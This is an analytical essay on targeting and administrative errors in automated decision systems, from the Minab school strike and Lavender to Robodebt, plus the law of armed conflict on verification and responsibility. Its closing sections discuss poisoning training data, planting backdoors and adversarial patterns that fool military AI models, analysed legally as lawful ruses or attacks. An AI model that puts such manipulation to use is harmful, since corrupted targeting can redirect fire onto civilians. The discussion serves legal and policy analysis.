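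In CNN's account, people overrode a warning from the software, which is the reverse of automation bias and complicates the charge of overreliance. Overreliance and ignored warnings could still have occurred in the same office, since accepting a suggested target and dismissing an alert about its age both fill the target list faster. The system's logs, which are secret, could probably settle much of this if they show whether Maven proposed the building, who opened its record and who dismissed the alert.

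### An error that needed no enemy

No public account suggests that anyone falsified data about the school. The Iranians built a wall, painted a playground and let the school advertise online. An army normally has to build decoys to make its enemy waste missiles, but if the enemy doesn't check its records, moving out of a building can have the same effect.

Speed made checking harder, but the United States had some control over the pace because it helped choose the day the war began. If an analyst needs two hours to compare one record with a recent photograph and search the internet, fifty analysts could check 1,000 first-day targets in a 40-hour week. The Israeli military says that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war, so a check on this scale looks feasible, although planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks. Checking would have been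 much harder once the war started. Centcom had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about 460 a day, and the same fifty analysts could check only 200 in an eight-hour day.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people to do the work. Software that proposes targets faster adds to the work of the few people still doing it.

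The public knows about this error because it killed children in a town where relatives could speak to reporters and satellites could photograph the ruins. A strike on an empty warehouse based on an equally old record would have attracted little attention. The case therefore shows how an outdated record can lead to a strike, but not how many other first-day targets were also wrong.

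## Earlier misreadings in war and civil government

Centcom has not published its inquiry into the Minab strike, but governments have released detailed investigations of several older mistakes. Readers can often tell from these whether the data were wrong, the software was wrong, or people concluded too much from a correct output. Writers cite many of these cases as warnings about AI, though several involved no AI.

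### A correct radar track and a false report

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a then-new combat system that combines radar, computers and displays. Recent authors disagree about its role. Crootof writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner with the icon of a fighter jet and that the crew deferred to it. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew dismissed a correct warning from the software.

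The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) largely settles this. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded what Aegis tracked second by second. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until a missile hit it at 13,500 feet. Its transponder, which answers radar signals with an identifying code, sent the civilian code 6760 throughout.

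The mistaken report of a fighter came from a separate control box that queried transponders and checked for replies from a chosen spot. The sailor responsible for identification selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. An operator had to move the box's range setting by hand, so the box kept checking for replies near the airport as the airliner flew on. It picked up a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The sailor announced a possible F-14, and another operator attached an F-14 label to the airliner's symbol on the large screen.

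So the label that Crootof mentions existed, but a person put it there. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that nobody had ever advertised that it could. Kahn and colleagues are closer to the truth, although Aegis provided less than a warning. It showed a civilian code and a rising altitude, which the crew had to look up and interpret. The code alone didn't prove that the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes too.

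The crew also got the altitude wrong. In the last half minute before Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer called out that the aircraft was descending, although the console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the console, and later explained, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone already convinced of a story unconsciously bends new data to fit it. Fogarty thought the petty officer might also have mistaken the shrinking distance for altitude. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a later account by the director of the Navy's history office, gives another explanation. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that the frigate USS Sides was using for it. It reassigned 4474 to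 an American jet that was descending towards an aircraft carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, the answer he got correctly described the jet, not the airliner. Fogarty's timeline offers some support for this, since it shows one operator calling up a track numbered 4474 about two minutes before the launch, 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. But Fogarty did not draw that conclusion. If Cox is right, Aegis gave correct information in a form that was very easy to misread.

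The design had other faults. The large screens could not show altitude. Fogarty recommended adding it and making the control box follow the selected aircraft.

Senior officers disagreed about whether the mistakes changed the outcome. Crowe thought that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would probably have fired anyway. General George Crist, the head of Centcom, thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that a captain who relied only on Aegis's data might not have fired. The captain of the Sides, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft climbing and judged it no threat. This supports Fogarty's view, although the aircraft was not heading toward the Sides.

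The crew also read too much into the airliner's failure to answer radio warnings. Its pilot was probably busy with air traffic control and not listening on the emergency frequency. The airliner did not give off the radar signals of an F-14 either, but the crew discounted this because an F-14 can fly with its radar off. Experience may have made a fighter seem more likely. In the previous month, US ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners, even though more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the region each week.

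### Aircraft that software took for missiles

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the error came from the software itself. On the night of 22 March, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, reports that the battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

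The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path and partly by their failure to answer an electronic identification query. Its criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a jet descending to land happened to meet the criteria. The Tornado did not answer the query, most likely because its identification equipment had lost power without alerting the crew. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

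The Patriot crew saw a missile symbol coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The computer had mistaken a jet for a missile, and would probably have reclassified it as its path changed if they had waited. Their decision to fire looks like automation bias, but waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

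American and British investigators emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Centcom attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the broad criteria, the crew's training and the rules of engagement. A working transponder would have prevented the shootdown, and narrower criteria might have prevented it too.

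Patriots also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that spring, killing its pilot, Nathan White. In a 2004 article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Thomas Ricks reported that investigators had traced the shootdown to operators at two batteries. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. It found that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic", which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft.

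The Board's figures show the base-rate problem in a real war. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They also shot down two coalition aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 of the coalition's 41,000 flights. Although that rate is low, friendly aircraft made up two of the 11 targets in these figures, or 18%. The Board recommended giving operators more control and fixing the identification equipment, which had already performed badly in many exercises.

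Crews still make such mistakes. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American jet for an anti-ship missile and shot it down. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that Houthi forces in Yemen had fired dozens of missiles at the Navy in the preceding months, and that the ship's captain lost the command in January 2025.

### Eight hours watching the wrong car

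The Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021 seems to have involved only people inferring more than the evidence supported. Three days after an attack at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla and killed ten civilians, including seven children. According to General Kenneth McKenzie's account to reporters, published by U.S. Central Command (2021), people chose the car and decided what its occupants were doing.

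Some of the intelligence was good. McKenzie said that one compound in the city definitely had links to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and that militants fired rockets from it less than 24 hours after the strike. Other reports said that the next attack would involve a white Corolla. On the morning of the 29th, a white Corolla stopped at the compound, but Corollas are very common in Kabul, so this was weak evidence that analysts had found the right car.

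They followed the car, driven by an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for eight hours, and much of what they saw seemed to confirm their suspicion. Its occupants received a bag, which worried those watching because the airport attacker had used a computer bag, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. Men later loaded the boot with items that analysts took for explosives. When the missile hit, the fireball was much larger than expected, which seemed to prove them right, but investigators later concluded that a propane tank had probably caused it.

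Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, found that the intelligence had probably been sound. The mistake was inferring that the reports referred to that particular house and car. Said also found that the teams operating the drones could add context only through a chat system, and that footage from two minutes before the strike showed a child at the compound. The child would have been easier to miss live because, according to Airwars, officials noted that the surveillance feed made civilians harder to identify.

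McKenzie said that the strike was not rushed, but also that his forces had not had time to learn the target's normal pattern of life. Both statements can be true. Another hour of video adds little if the people watching it interpret every stop and every bag according to their first guess. Checking who owned the car might have been more useful than adding a sixth drone.

Said warned against applying the findings to the drone programme as a whole, because this was a defensive strike under time pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises the findings as too narrow. The article is right that the central mistake, linking a true report to the wrong car, could also happen in a planned strike, although more time would give analysts more chances to catch it.

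Crootof quotes a finding that misidentification caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in the Afghan war. The finding probably comes from CNA, a research organisation with close ties to the US Navy. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* describes an analysis that identified 12 pathways to harm in more than 2,000 incidents from 20 years of military operations. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021) groups the causes into three types of collateral damage and two of misidentification. In collateral damage, an attack on a real target also harms civilians, while in misidentification the attackers mistake civilians for a target.

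The finding suggests that soldiers often mistook civilians for enemies before AI targeting tools were in wide use, so a fair test of such a tool would compare it with human performance, not perfection. But the finding refers to half of the incidents, not half of the deaths, and it doesn't show how many strikes went wrong. It also doesn't separate errors caused by false data from those caused by bad reasoning.

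### Lavender's scores and the twenty-second check

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 for possible membership of an armed group. The officers said that at one point the system had marked as many as 37,000 people.

According to the passage quoted in Programmable Mutter's *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war*, the army gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists early in the war. They did not have to check why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was male. The army gave this approval although it knew the system made what it regarded as errors in about 10% of cases.

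According to +972's sources, the 10% figure came from checking several hundred people whom Lavender had already marked, about 90% of whom turned out to have links to Hamas. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 errors. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on what the checkers counted as a link and on the score that put someone on the list, which changed during the war. If Lavender had instead wrongly marked 10% of all the civilians it scored, most of the people on its list would be civilians, as in the earlier base-rate calculation.

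The 20-second check could catch only some of these errors. The armed groups' fighters were men, so a woman on the list was probably there by mistake. If the errors had fallen equally on men and women, checking the target's sex would have removed half of them. But the sources also described errors that this check would often miss, such as when the system marked a man who had the same name as a fighter, or someone using a phone that a fighter had once owned.

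The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If Kahn and colleagues are right that commanders' tolerance for uncertainty mattered more than rushed checks, the main problem was a decision to accept known errors, which better training in reading the scores would not have solved. Nobody has published the logs or target files that could settle the dispute, so the reported error rate for Lavender and the reported length of the checks remain unconfirmed.

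### Fortnightly incomes that nobody earned

Over-inference can do large-scale harm without AI. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax office records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight. If this was more than the person had reported, the government might demand repayment.

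Take a woman who works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight and is unemployed for the other half, when she correctly reports no earnings and receives A$500 a fortnight. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.)

| | What happened | What averaging implied |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
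| Benefit due in each of those fortnights | A$500 | A$50 |
| Overpayment in each of those fortnights | A$0 | A$450 |
| Total debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The tax office had her correct annual income, A$26,000, and the software divided it correctly into fortnights. But an annual total doesn't show when someone earned the money. A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it from the welfare agency would have the same total, so the calculation could not distinguish his case from hers. Averaging works only for people with steady incomes, and many people claim benefits because their income is unsteady.

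The scheme also made people responsible for disproving the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old, and if they didn't reply, the government could rely on the average. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Officials had received legal advice before it began that averaging was not a lawful basis for the debts.

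### Risk scores and Dutch parents

In the Netherlands, the tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of abusing childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases and scored applications by the risk that they were incorrect. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials got no explanation for the high scores.

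One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the tax administration still held dual-nationality records for about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted years earlier. Even if accurate, the nationality records were an improper basis for deciding whom to investigate.

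Parents could also file an incorrect application without committing fraud, for example by forgetting a signature or misjudging the hours of childcare. But officials often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, which could mean a bill of tens of thousands of euros, and they refused repayment plans to parents they classed as deliberate offenders. A parliamentary committee called the result an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

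The model caused only part of this. Many parents came under suspicion because investigators had targeted a childcare agency they used. Officials and courts also read the law as requiring harsh repayments, so parents would have faced ruinous demands for small mistakes even if the risk scores had been perfectly accurate.

### Arrests after face matches

Police face-recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database and returns the most similar faces. It can return a list even if that person isn't in the database, so the top result may only be the closest lookalike.

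In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a poor security camera image from the shop to an old driving licence photograph of Williams. The match report carried a warning in capital letters that the match was only a lead, not grounds for arrest. Police then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked Williams. The contractor had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

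The contractor's choice depended heavily on the software's match, so it added less evidence than it appeared to, as happens when two systems share a source. The software had searched a large database for someone who resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing photographs with the same video was likely to choose the same person.

Even a real eyewitness may not correct a false match. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Facial recognition software had matched her to a 2015 mugshot, although the police had access to a newer photograph, and the victim then picked the old picture from a line-up. Nobody had described the woman involved in the carjacking as pregnant. In 2024 the city settled with Williams for $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer make arrests based only on a face match, or on a line-up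 that followed directly from one.

By January 2025, the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed facial recognition matches. In these cases the software usually picked the wrong person, but the police treated the resemblance as an identification. They often skipped simple checks, such as asking where the suspect had been at the time.

### Citizenship inferred from joined records

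In 2025 the U.S. Department of Homeland Security linked SAVE, its system for checking immigration status, to Social Security records and let states submit voter lists in bulk. That October, Texas announced that it had checked more than 18 million registered voters and found 2,724 "potential noncitizens". Travis County officials then found that about a quarter of the 97 voters flagged there had already shown the state proof of citizenship.

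Much of the error probably comes from stale data. A Social Security record may show the citizenship status someone had when they applied for a number, and people who later become citizens don't always update it. The record was correct when an official made it, as was the military label on the Minab school.

If a quarter of the flags across Texas were wrong, they would have affected about 680 citizens, or roughly one registered voter in 26,000. An official could truthfully call the check more than 99.99% accurate even though one flag in four would be false. Travis County may not be typical of the state, and its figure covers only people whose proof was already on file, so the true share could be higher or lower. Texas counties write to flagged voters and can cancel the registration of anyone who doesn't prove citizenship within 30 days. As with Robodebt, a person who misses a letter can seem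 to confirm the error by not replying.

Purchased data may be even harder to check. Programmable Mutter points out that no strong legal controls stop the US military from buying information that companies have gathered about Americans, and that language models make it much easier to combine such sources into a profile of one person. An agency that buys phone locations might find a phone at a mosque every Friday and record its owner as a Muslim, though the owner could be the caretaker or a taxi driver. The seller may not know who owns the phone, and the owner will rarely learn that the record exists.

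### Where the errors began

Most of these cases had more than one cause, but the main failure came at different points.

| Case | Data | Output | Human conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Correct track, plus a stray military code | Correct track and altitude | The crew attached the code to the wrong aircraft and reported a descent |
| Tornado | No reply from a faulty transponder | Wrong: a missile | The crew accepted the output |
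| Kabul | Largely sound reports | No known automated identification | Analysts linked the reports to the wrong car |
| Lavender, as reported | Some names and phones linked to the wrong people | Wrong for about 10% of those marked | Officers approved targets after little checking |
| Robodebt | Mostly correct annual incomes | Correct averages | The government treated averages as actual earnings |
| Dutch benefits | Nationality used as a sign of risk | A score for possible errors | Officials treated mistakes as abuse |
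| Face matches | Poor or old photographs | A lookalike | Police treated a lead as an identification |
| Texas voters | Some outdated citizenship records | Some false flags | Counties could cancel voters who did not reply |

More accurate software would have helped the Tornado's crew and Robert Williams, but not the family in Kabul or the people who received Robodebt letters, since the Robodebt calculation was already correct. Better data would have helped the Texas voters most. None of the inquiries found that an adversary had falsified the data, although one could fairly easily send a transponder code like the stray one that misled the Vincennes's crew.

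These cases can't show how often such systems fail, because they are known only through exposure. The Vincennes had data tapes, and no government could hide the deaths of an airliner's passengers. Journalists could reach the Kabul compound, and Robodebt sent letters to hundreds of thousands of people who could compare them. A family killed in a remote village may have no such witnesses, and a man arrested after a face match may never learn that the police used one. Successes are also hard to see. Defending his forces' record in Kabul, McKenzie said they had thwarted other attacks, but conceded that it was "very difficult to prove the negative".

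The Patriot figures come closest to a failure rate because the Defense Science Board counted flights as well as shootdowns. But they leave out every case in which a battery mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile and did not fire.

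## Legal and ethical arguments about responsibility

Few of the people behind these mistakes meant to kill civilians or cheat benefit claimants. How much they are to blame depends largely on what they should have checked before they acted. If an enemy falsified the data, that enemy may share the blame, but lawyers disagree about how much.

### What a commander must check

Under the law of armed conflict, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The rule appears in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not joined. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the rule as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

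Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, explain what the duty involves. A step is feasible if it is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Commanders must consider the information they have and any more they could reasonably have obtained, and take steps to check that it is reliable. Below a minimum level of certainty, they must presume that a person or building is civilian. How much more certainty they need depends on the situation, so a headquarters that chooses when to strike must verify its targets more thoroughly than a patrol returning fire in an ambush. By this standard, planners probably should have considered the Minab school's website, even if none of them had opened it.

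The legal test is whether the commander's decision was reasonable at the time, regardless of its result. A commander who bombs a warehouse without checking it violates the duty to take precautions even if the warehouse turns out to be full of artillery shells, but one who takes every feasible precaution and still kills civilians by mistake does not.

Sari and Evans apply the duty to a fictional case from a set of ethics cards that a British defence laboratory helped to develop. A commander orders an urgent strike on a system's recommendation, but the system's data or analysis on civilian movements is flawed, and the strike causes excessive civilian harm. Sari and Evans argue that the commander could lawfully have relied on the system if it could itself meet the legal standard. Otherwise, staff had to review its output. Striking without either assurance would be "no better than flipping a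 coin". That comparison is too harsh statistically, since a system that is right 90% of the time is much better than a coin, but a commander with no grounds for believing the system is that accurate can't use its accuracy as a defence.

Letting a machine apply the law and requiring full human review are both difficult. For a machine to apply the law, its designers would have to express "certain enough" as a number, but Sari and Evans point out that nobody has agreed whether a high level of certainty means 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. Even with an agreed number, a score would overstate the probability where real launchers are rarer than in the test images. Full human review uses up the time that the system was meant to save. Commanders may, however, rely on specialists who have tested the software rather than test it themselves.

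### Whether an unexplained score is enough

Sometimes not even the engineers can say why a system gave a building a high score. The online magazine Responsible Statecraft argues that the law assumes a human attacker who can state the factual basis for believing that a target is lawful, and that the rules cannot be enforced if nobody can state that basis. *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), published on Articles of War, the blog of West Point's Lieber Institute, likewise calls for more emphasis on explainable AI in targeting. Liz O'Sullivan, who resigned from a technology company in protest at its work, said that it "simply will not do" to have no answer to why a weapon killed someone.

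*I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019), an article about the limits of human deliberation, quotes O'Sullivan. Human judgement can be opaque, as AI models can. An officer can't observe an informant's thoughts, and an experienced analyst may recognise a launcher without being able to explain how. Armies use both sources and trust them partly because they have been right before. Pfaff calls this a reliabilist approach and thinks it suits a model that identifies tanks, because people can check the model's answers against the sensor data.

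Requiring explanations could also lead to more deaths. Kwik and Van Engers (2021) note in *Algorithmic fog of war* that opaque models give up transparency for better performance. If, for example, an opaque system wrongly marks 50 of every 1,000 targets and an explainable one wrongly marks 150, the explanations would have to help reviewers catch 100 of those 150 errors just to match the opaque system without review. Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations are more useful to the engineers who repair a system than to the people who use it, and that they may make users overconfident.

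An explanation is not always necessary, but a good track record is rarely sufficient, even for a human source. If an informant reports launchers in a warehouse, an intelligence officer can ask how they know and find out whether they have a quarrel with the owner. According to *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, a reasonable targeting decision requires a fair evaluation of the sources, data and methods behind an assessment, as well as its uncertainties and possible alternative explanations. A track record also applies only to similar questions. An informant who was right about 18 of 20 convoys may know nothing about warehouses, and a model that recognises launchers well has no track record of identifying what nearby buildings are used for.

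An unexplained score can support a reasonable belief if the army has measured how often such scores are right for similar targets in similar conditions, and staff have compared the score with independent evidence. Without those measurements, a high score is a poor reason to attack, though it is a good reason to send a drone for another look.

### Who answers for a wrong record

A US official said the failures behind the Minab strike went back years and involved "multiple layers of potential missteps", according to the Californian broadcaster KEYT. When so many people contribute to a mistake, each can blame someone else. The officer who approved the strike trusted the file. The analysts responsible for the file had thousands of others to maintain, and the supplier delivered the software the contract specified. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) describes this as a problem for international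 criminal law, which assigns guilt to a leader, commander or direct perpetrator, whereas decisions made with AI also depend on design choices and training data.

Under US Army regulations, "Commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do," a line Major Emily Bobenrieth quotes in *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict for AI-Enabled Cyber Operations* (Articles of War, 2025). Criminal responsibility is narrower. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent a subordinate's crime if the commander knew or should have known about it. But if the subordinate made an honest mistake, such as misidentifying a building, there may have been no crime to prevent.

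In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo explains that a commander's gross failure to verify a target can help prove a war crime, although failing to take precautions is not in itself one. Such a gross failure can be evidence that the attackers intended to hit civilians, knew they would, or were reckless, meaning that they consciously accepted the risk. Bo adds that planners would violate the duty to take precautions by feeding outdated data into a targeting system that could have flagged its age.

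Bo thinks the failures at Minab were so obvious that it would be hard to argue that those responsible neither intended an unlawful attack nor accepted the risk of one. The public evidence doesn't support intent, since the record described a military site. Recklessness is more plausible, but only for people who knew how weak the evidence was. Bo wrote in March, months before CNN's sources said that senior officials had received warnings about the data's age. On the earlier estimate, a single seven-year-old record is 87% likely to be correct, so someone who approved one such target could plausibly have thought it sound. But the chance that 100 such records are all correct is less than one in a million. Anyone who understood this and approved the whole list without checking it accepted that some targets would be wrong, though not necessarily that one would be a school.

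The outcome may also depend on which court hears the case. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.

Suppliers face less legal risk. Sari and Evans write that the law of armed conflict does not oblige companies to make products that comply with it. Crootof writes that US military contractors are indemnified against product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the losses from defects. Governments could write legal requirements into their contracts, as Bobenrieth suggests, but they cannot transfer their own duties to a company or to an ally whose AI supplied the intelligence.

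A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty of a crime. According to Human Rights Watch, a government that violates the laws of war must make full reparation, including compensation. The claim that responsibility disappears therefore applies mostly to criminal law. An institution can also be at fault when most of its staff behaved reasonably, because somebody decided how many analysts to employ and whether to connect the databases. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed staffing cuts among the causes. Senior leaders, not the analyst who ran out of time, are responsible for those cuts.

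In practice, a state can avoid paying by not admitting that it broke the law. AP (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame. Later in July, Iran renewed its demand for reparations, according to News Central TV's *Iran Demands Reparations Over Minab School Attack*.

### Paying the victims of accidents

Even a state that tries to obey the law may owe nothing to civilians its armed forces harm by accident. If the forces took every feasible precaution, they did nothing unlawful, and Crootof notes that neither international nor domestic law gives the victims a remedy. Crootof accepts that only wilful wrongdoing should lead to criminal punishment, but calls the lack of a remedy a loophole and argues for a way to compensate the victims. Compensation would give them some recognition and redress, and give armed forces another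 reason to avoid mistakes.

The proposal suits data errors particularly well. At Minab, for example, outsiders can tell who probably fired the missile, but not who dismissed a warning. If families had to prove only who harmed them, secrecy about the targeting process would matter much less.

The financial incentive might be weak, though. A payment of $100,000 for each of the 156 people in the Minab prosecutor's count would total $15.6 million, very little compared with the cost of a war. A requirement to investigate every claim might change behaviour more than the payments would. Governments might also use payments to close cases that deserve prosecution, so a settlement should not prevent a criminal inquiry.

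### Contesting an inference in civil government

In civil government, an official can usually ask the person concerned before acting. Asking can improve accuracy, because people often know things about their own lives that no database records. Fairness also requires it, because a state that takes away someone's income based on a conclusion about them owes them the reasons and a real chance to answer.

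A right to correct one's records is not enough, because an agency can draw a false inference from correct records. In the earlier Robodebt example, the woman's recorded income was correct, but the agency wrongly assumed that her earnings were steady. If it had told her this, she could have replied that she didn't work in the second half of the year. She could not tell from a bare demand for payment what to dispute. Dutch parents had even less information, since the officials reviewing their applications did not know why the scores were high.

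EU data protection law restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and in some cases gives the person a right to contest them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. This matters for decision support systems because an agency can't necessarily avoid the rule by having someone else formally sign the refusal. In 2019 the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a further "right to reasonable inferences". It would require organisations to justify high-risk inferences in advance, including by showing that the data are relevant and the method reliable, and would let people challenge the results.

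Agencies object that revealing how a score works would help people cheat. This is a fair reason to keep some of a fraud model's indicators secret, but an agency can disclose what it concluded about a person and which of their records it used without publishing the whole formula. Agencies may also say that a score only selects cases for review, so there is no decision to contest. That is reasonable only if reviewers assess each case afresh rather than treating the score as evidence of guilt.

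The burden of proof matters as much as the right to reply. Robodebt let people respond but required them to disprove the debt, so people who had trouble gathering documents or writing an appeal were the most likely to pay. Individual appeals also leave a faulty method in place for everyone else, so agencies should have to re-examine a method when many people successfully challenge its results.

Armies can't give this right to people on a target list, because a warning would let real fighters escape. The officers who verify a target therefore have to look for the objections its occupants would raise. In the warehouse example, this would mean searching for the grain merchant's deed of sale.

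### Lawful tricks and poisoned models

The law allows armies to deceive each other with camouflage, decoys and false radio messages, as long as these ruses break no other rule. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, thinks that patterns designed to fool AI are usually lawful ruses too. If the deceived side then bombs a house by mistake, it normally remains the attacker and keeps all its duties to civilians.

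The analogy with camouflage works best when the deception only hides something. A uniform that a model can't recognise as a soldier's protects its wearer and adds little risk for civilians. But some deception redirects the enemy's fire. Kwik's example is the false intelligence that the British fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led the Germans to bomb civilian neighbourhoods. Data poisoning can both hide a target and redirect fire. If an army hides its launchers by swapping the labels "launcher" and "lorry" in the enemy's training data, the enemy's model may start to mark food lorries as launchers.

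In Articles of War's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik imagines an occupied town where AI-controlled sentry guns shoot people coming home from market. The occupier's enemy had handed out toy turtles with a pattern that the guns' software misclassified as a rifle, and all the victims were carrying one. (Researchers at MIT have made a turtle that fooled Google's image classifier in this way.) Kwik concludes that handing out the turtles was an unlawful attack on civilians, although the occupier's guns fired the shots.

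Cases without such clear intent are harder. Under the Oslo Manual, a 2020 statement of the law by experts, a person who interferes with a weapon is responsible if they choose its targets or intend it to fire indiscriminately. If they only foresee indiscriminate fire, the weapon's owner remains the attacker. Kwik would shift responsibility to the person who interfered in that case too, because the owner often can't detect the manipulation in time. In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, doubts that merely deflecting a weapon makes the defender an attacker, and says many cases between deflection and full control will be difficult to classify.

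Under Kwik's approach, ordinary poisoning is less likely to count as an attack than a backdoor, because whoever corrupts the training data usually can't foresee where and when the enemy will use the model, and the enemy has time to test it. Someone who triggers a backdoor chooses the moment, and so can foresee much more of the harm. Even so, the model's owner must keep monitoring it for any foreseeable and identifiable manipulation.

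Decision support systems complicate this further because a person makes the final choice. If a poisoned system marks a convoy of food lorries as a target and an officer orders a strike, responsibility depends on whether the officer's belief in the output was reasonable and whether the poisoner could foresee it. Kwik leaves both questions open. If the backdoor was undetectable and the officer made every feasible check, the officer has probably broken no rule. The poisoner may not have broken one either, if the harm was too remote to foresee. The lorry drivers' families would then depend on a compensation scheme like Crootof's.

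Some tricks could also be unlawful because they deceive a human officer rather than only a machine. It is perfidy to lead an enemy to believe that soldiers have protected status in order to betray that trust. Kwik tentatively argues that a machine can't be deceived in this sense, so causing an autonomous weapon to label soldiers as Red Cross staff may not be perfidy. The case for perfidy is stronger if a decision support system shows the false label to an officer, who cancels a strike because of it.

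### Poisoning in peacetime

The best time to poison a model is often before a war, when most of the law of armed conflict does not yet apply. In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Gary Corn and Eric Jensen consider the rules that apply in peacetime. They think data poisoning would rarely amount to a use of force, which the UN Charter generally forbids. It could still be unlawful intervention if it coerced a state in matters the state is entitled to decide for itself, but they argue that a carefully limited operation against China's AI data might avoid this. They do not advocate such operations. They note that states have long sabotaged each other in peacetime, and cite the doctored software that the United States supplied to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s, which eventually led to a major pipeline disaster.

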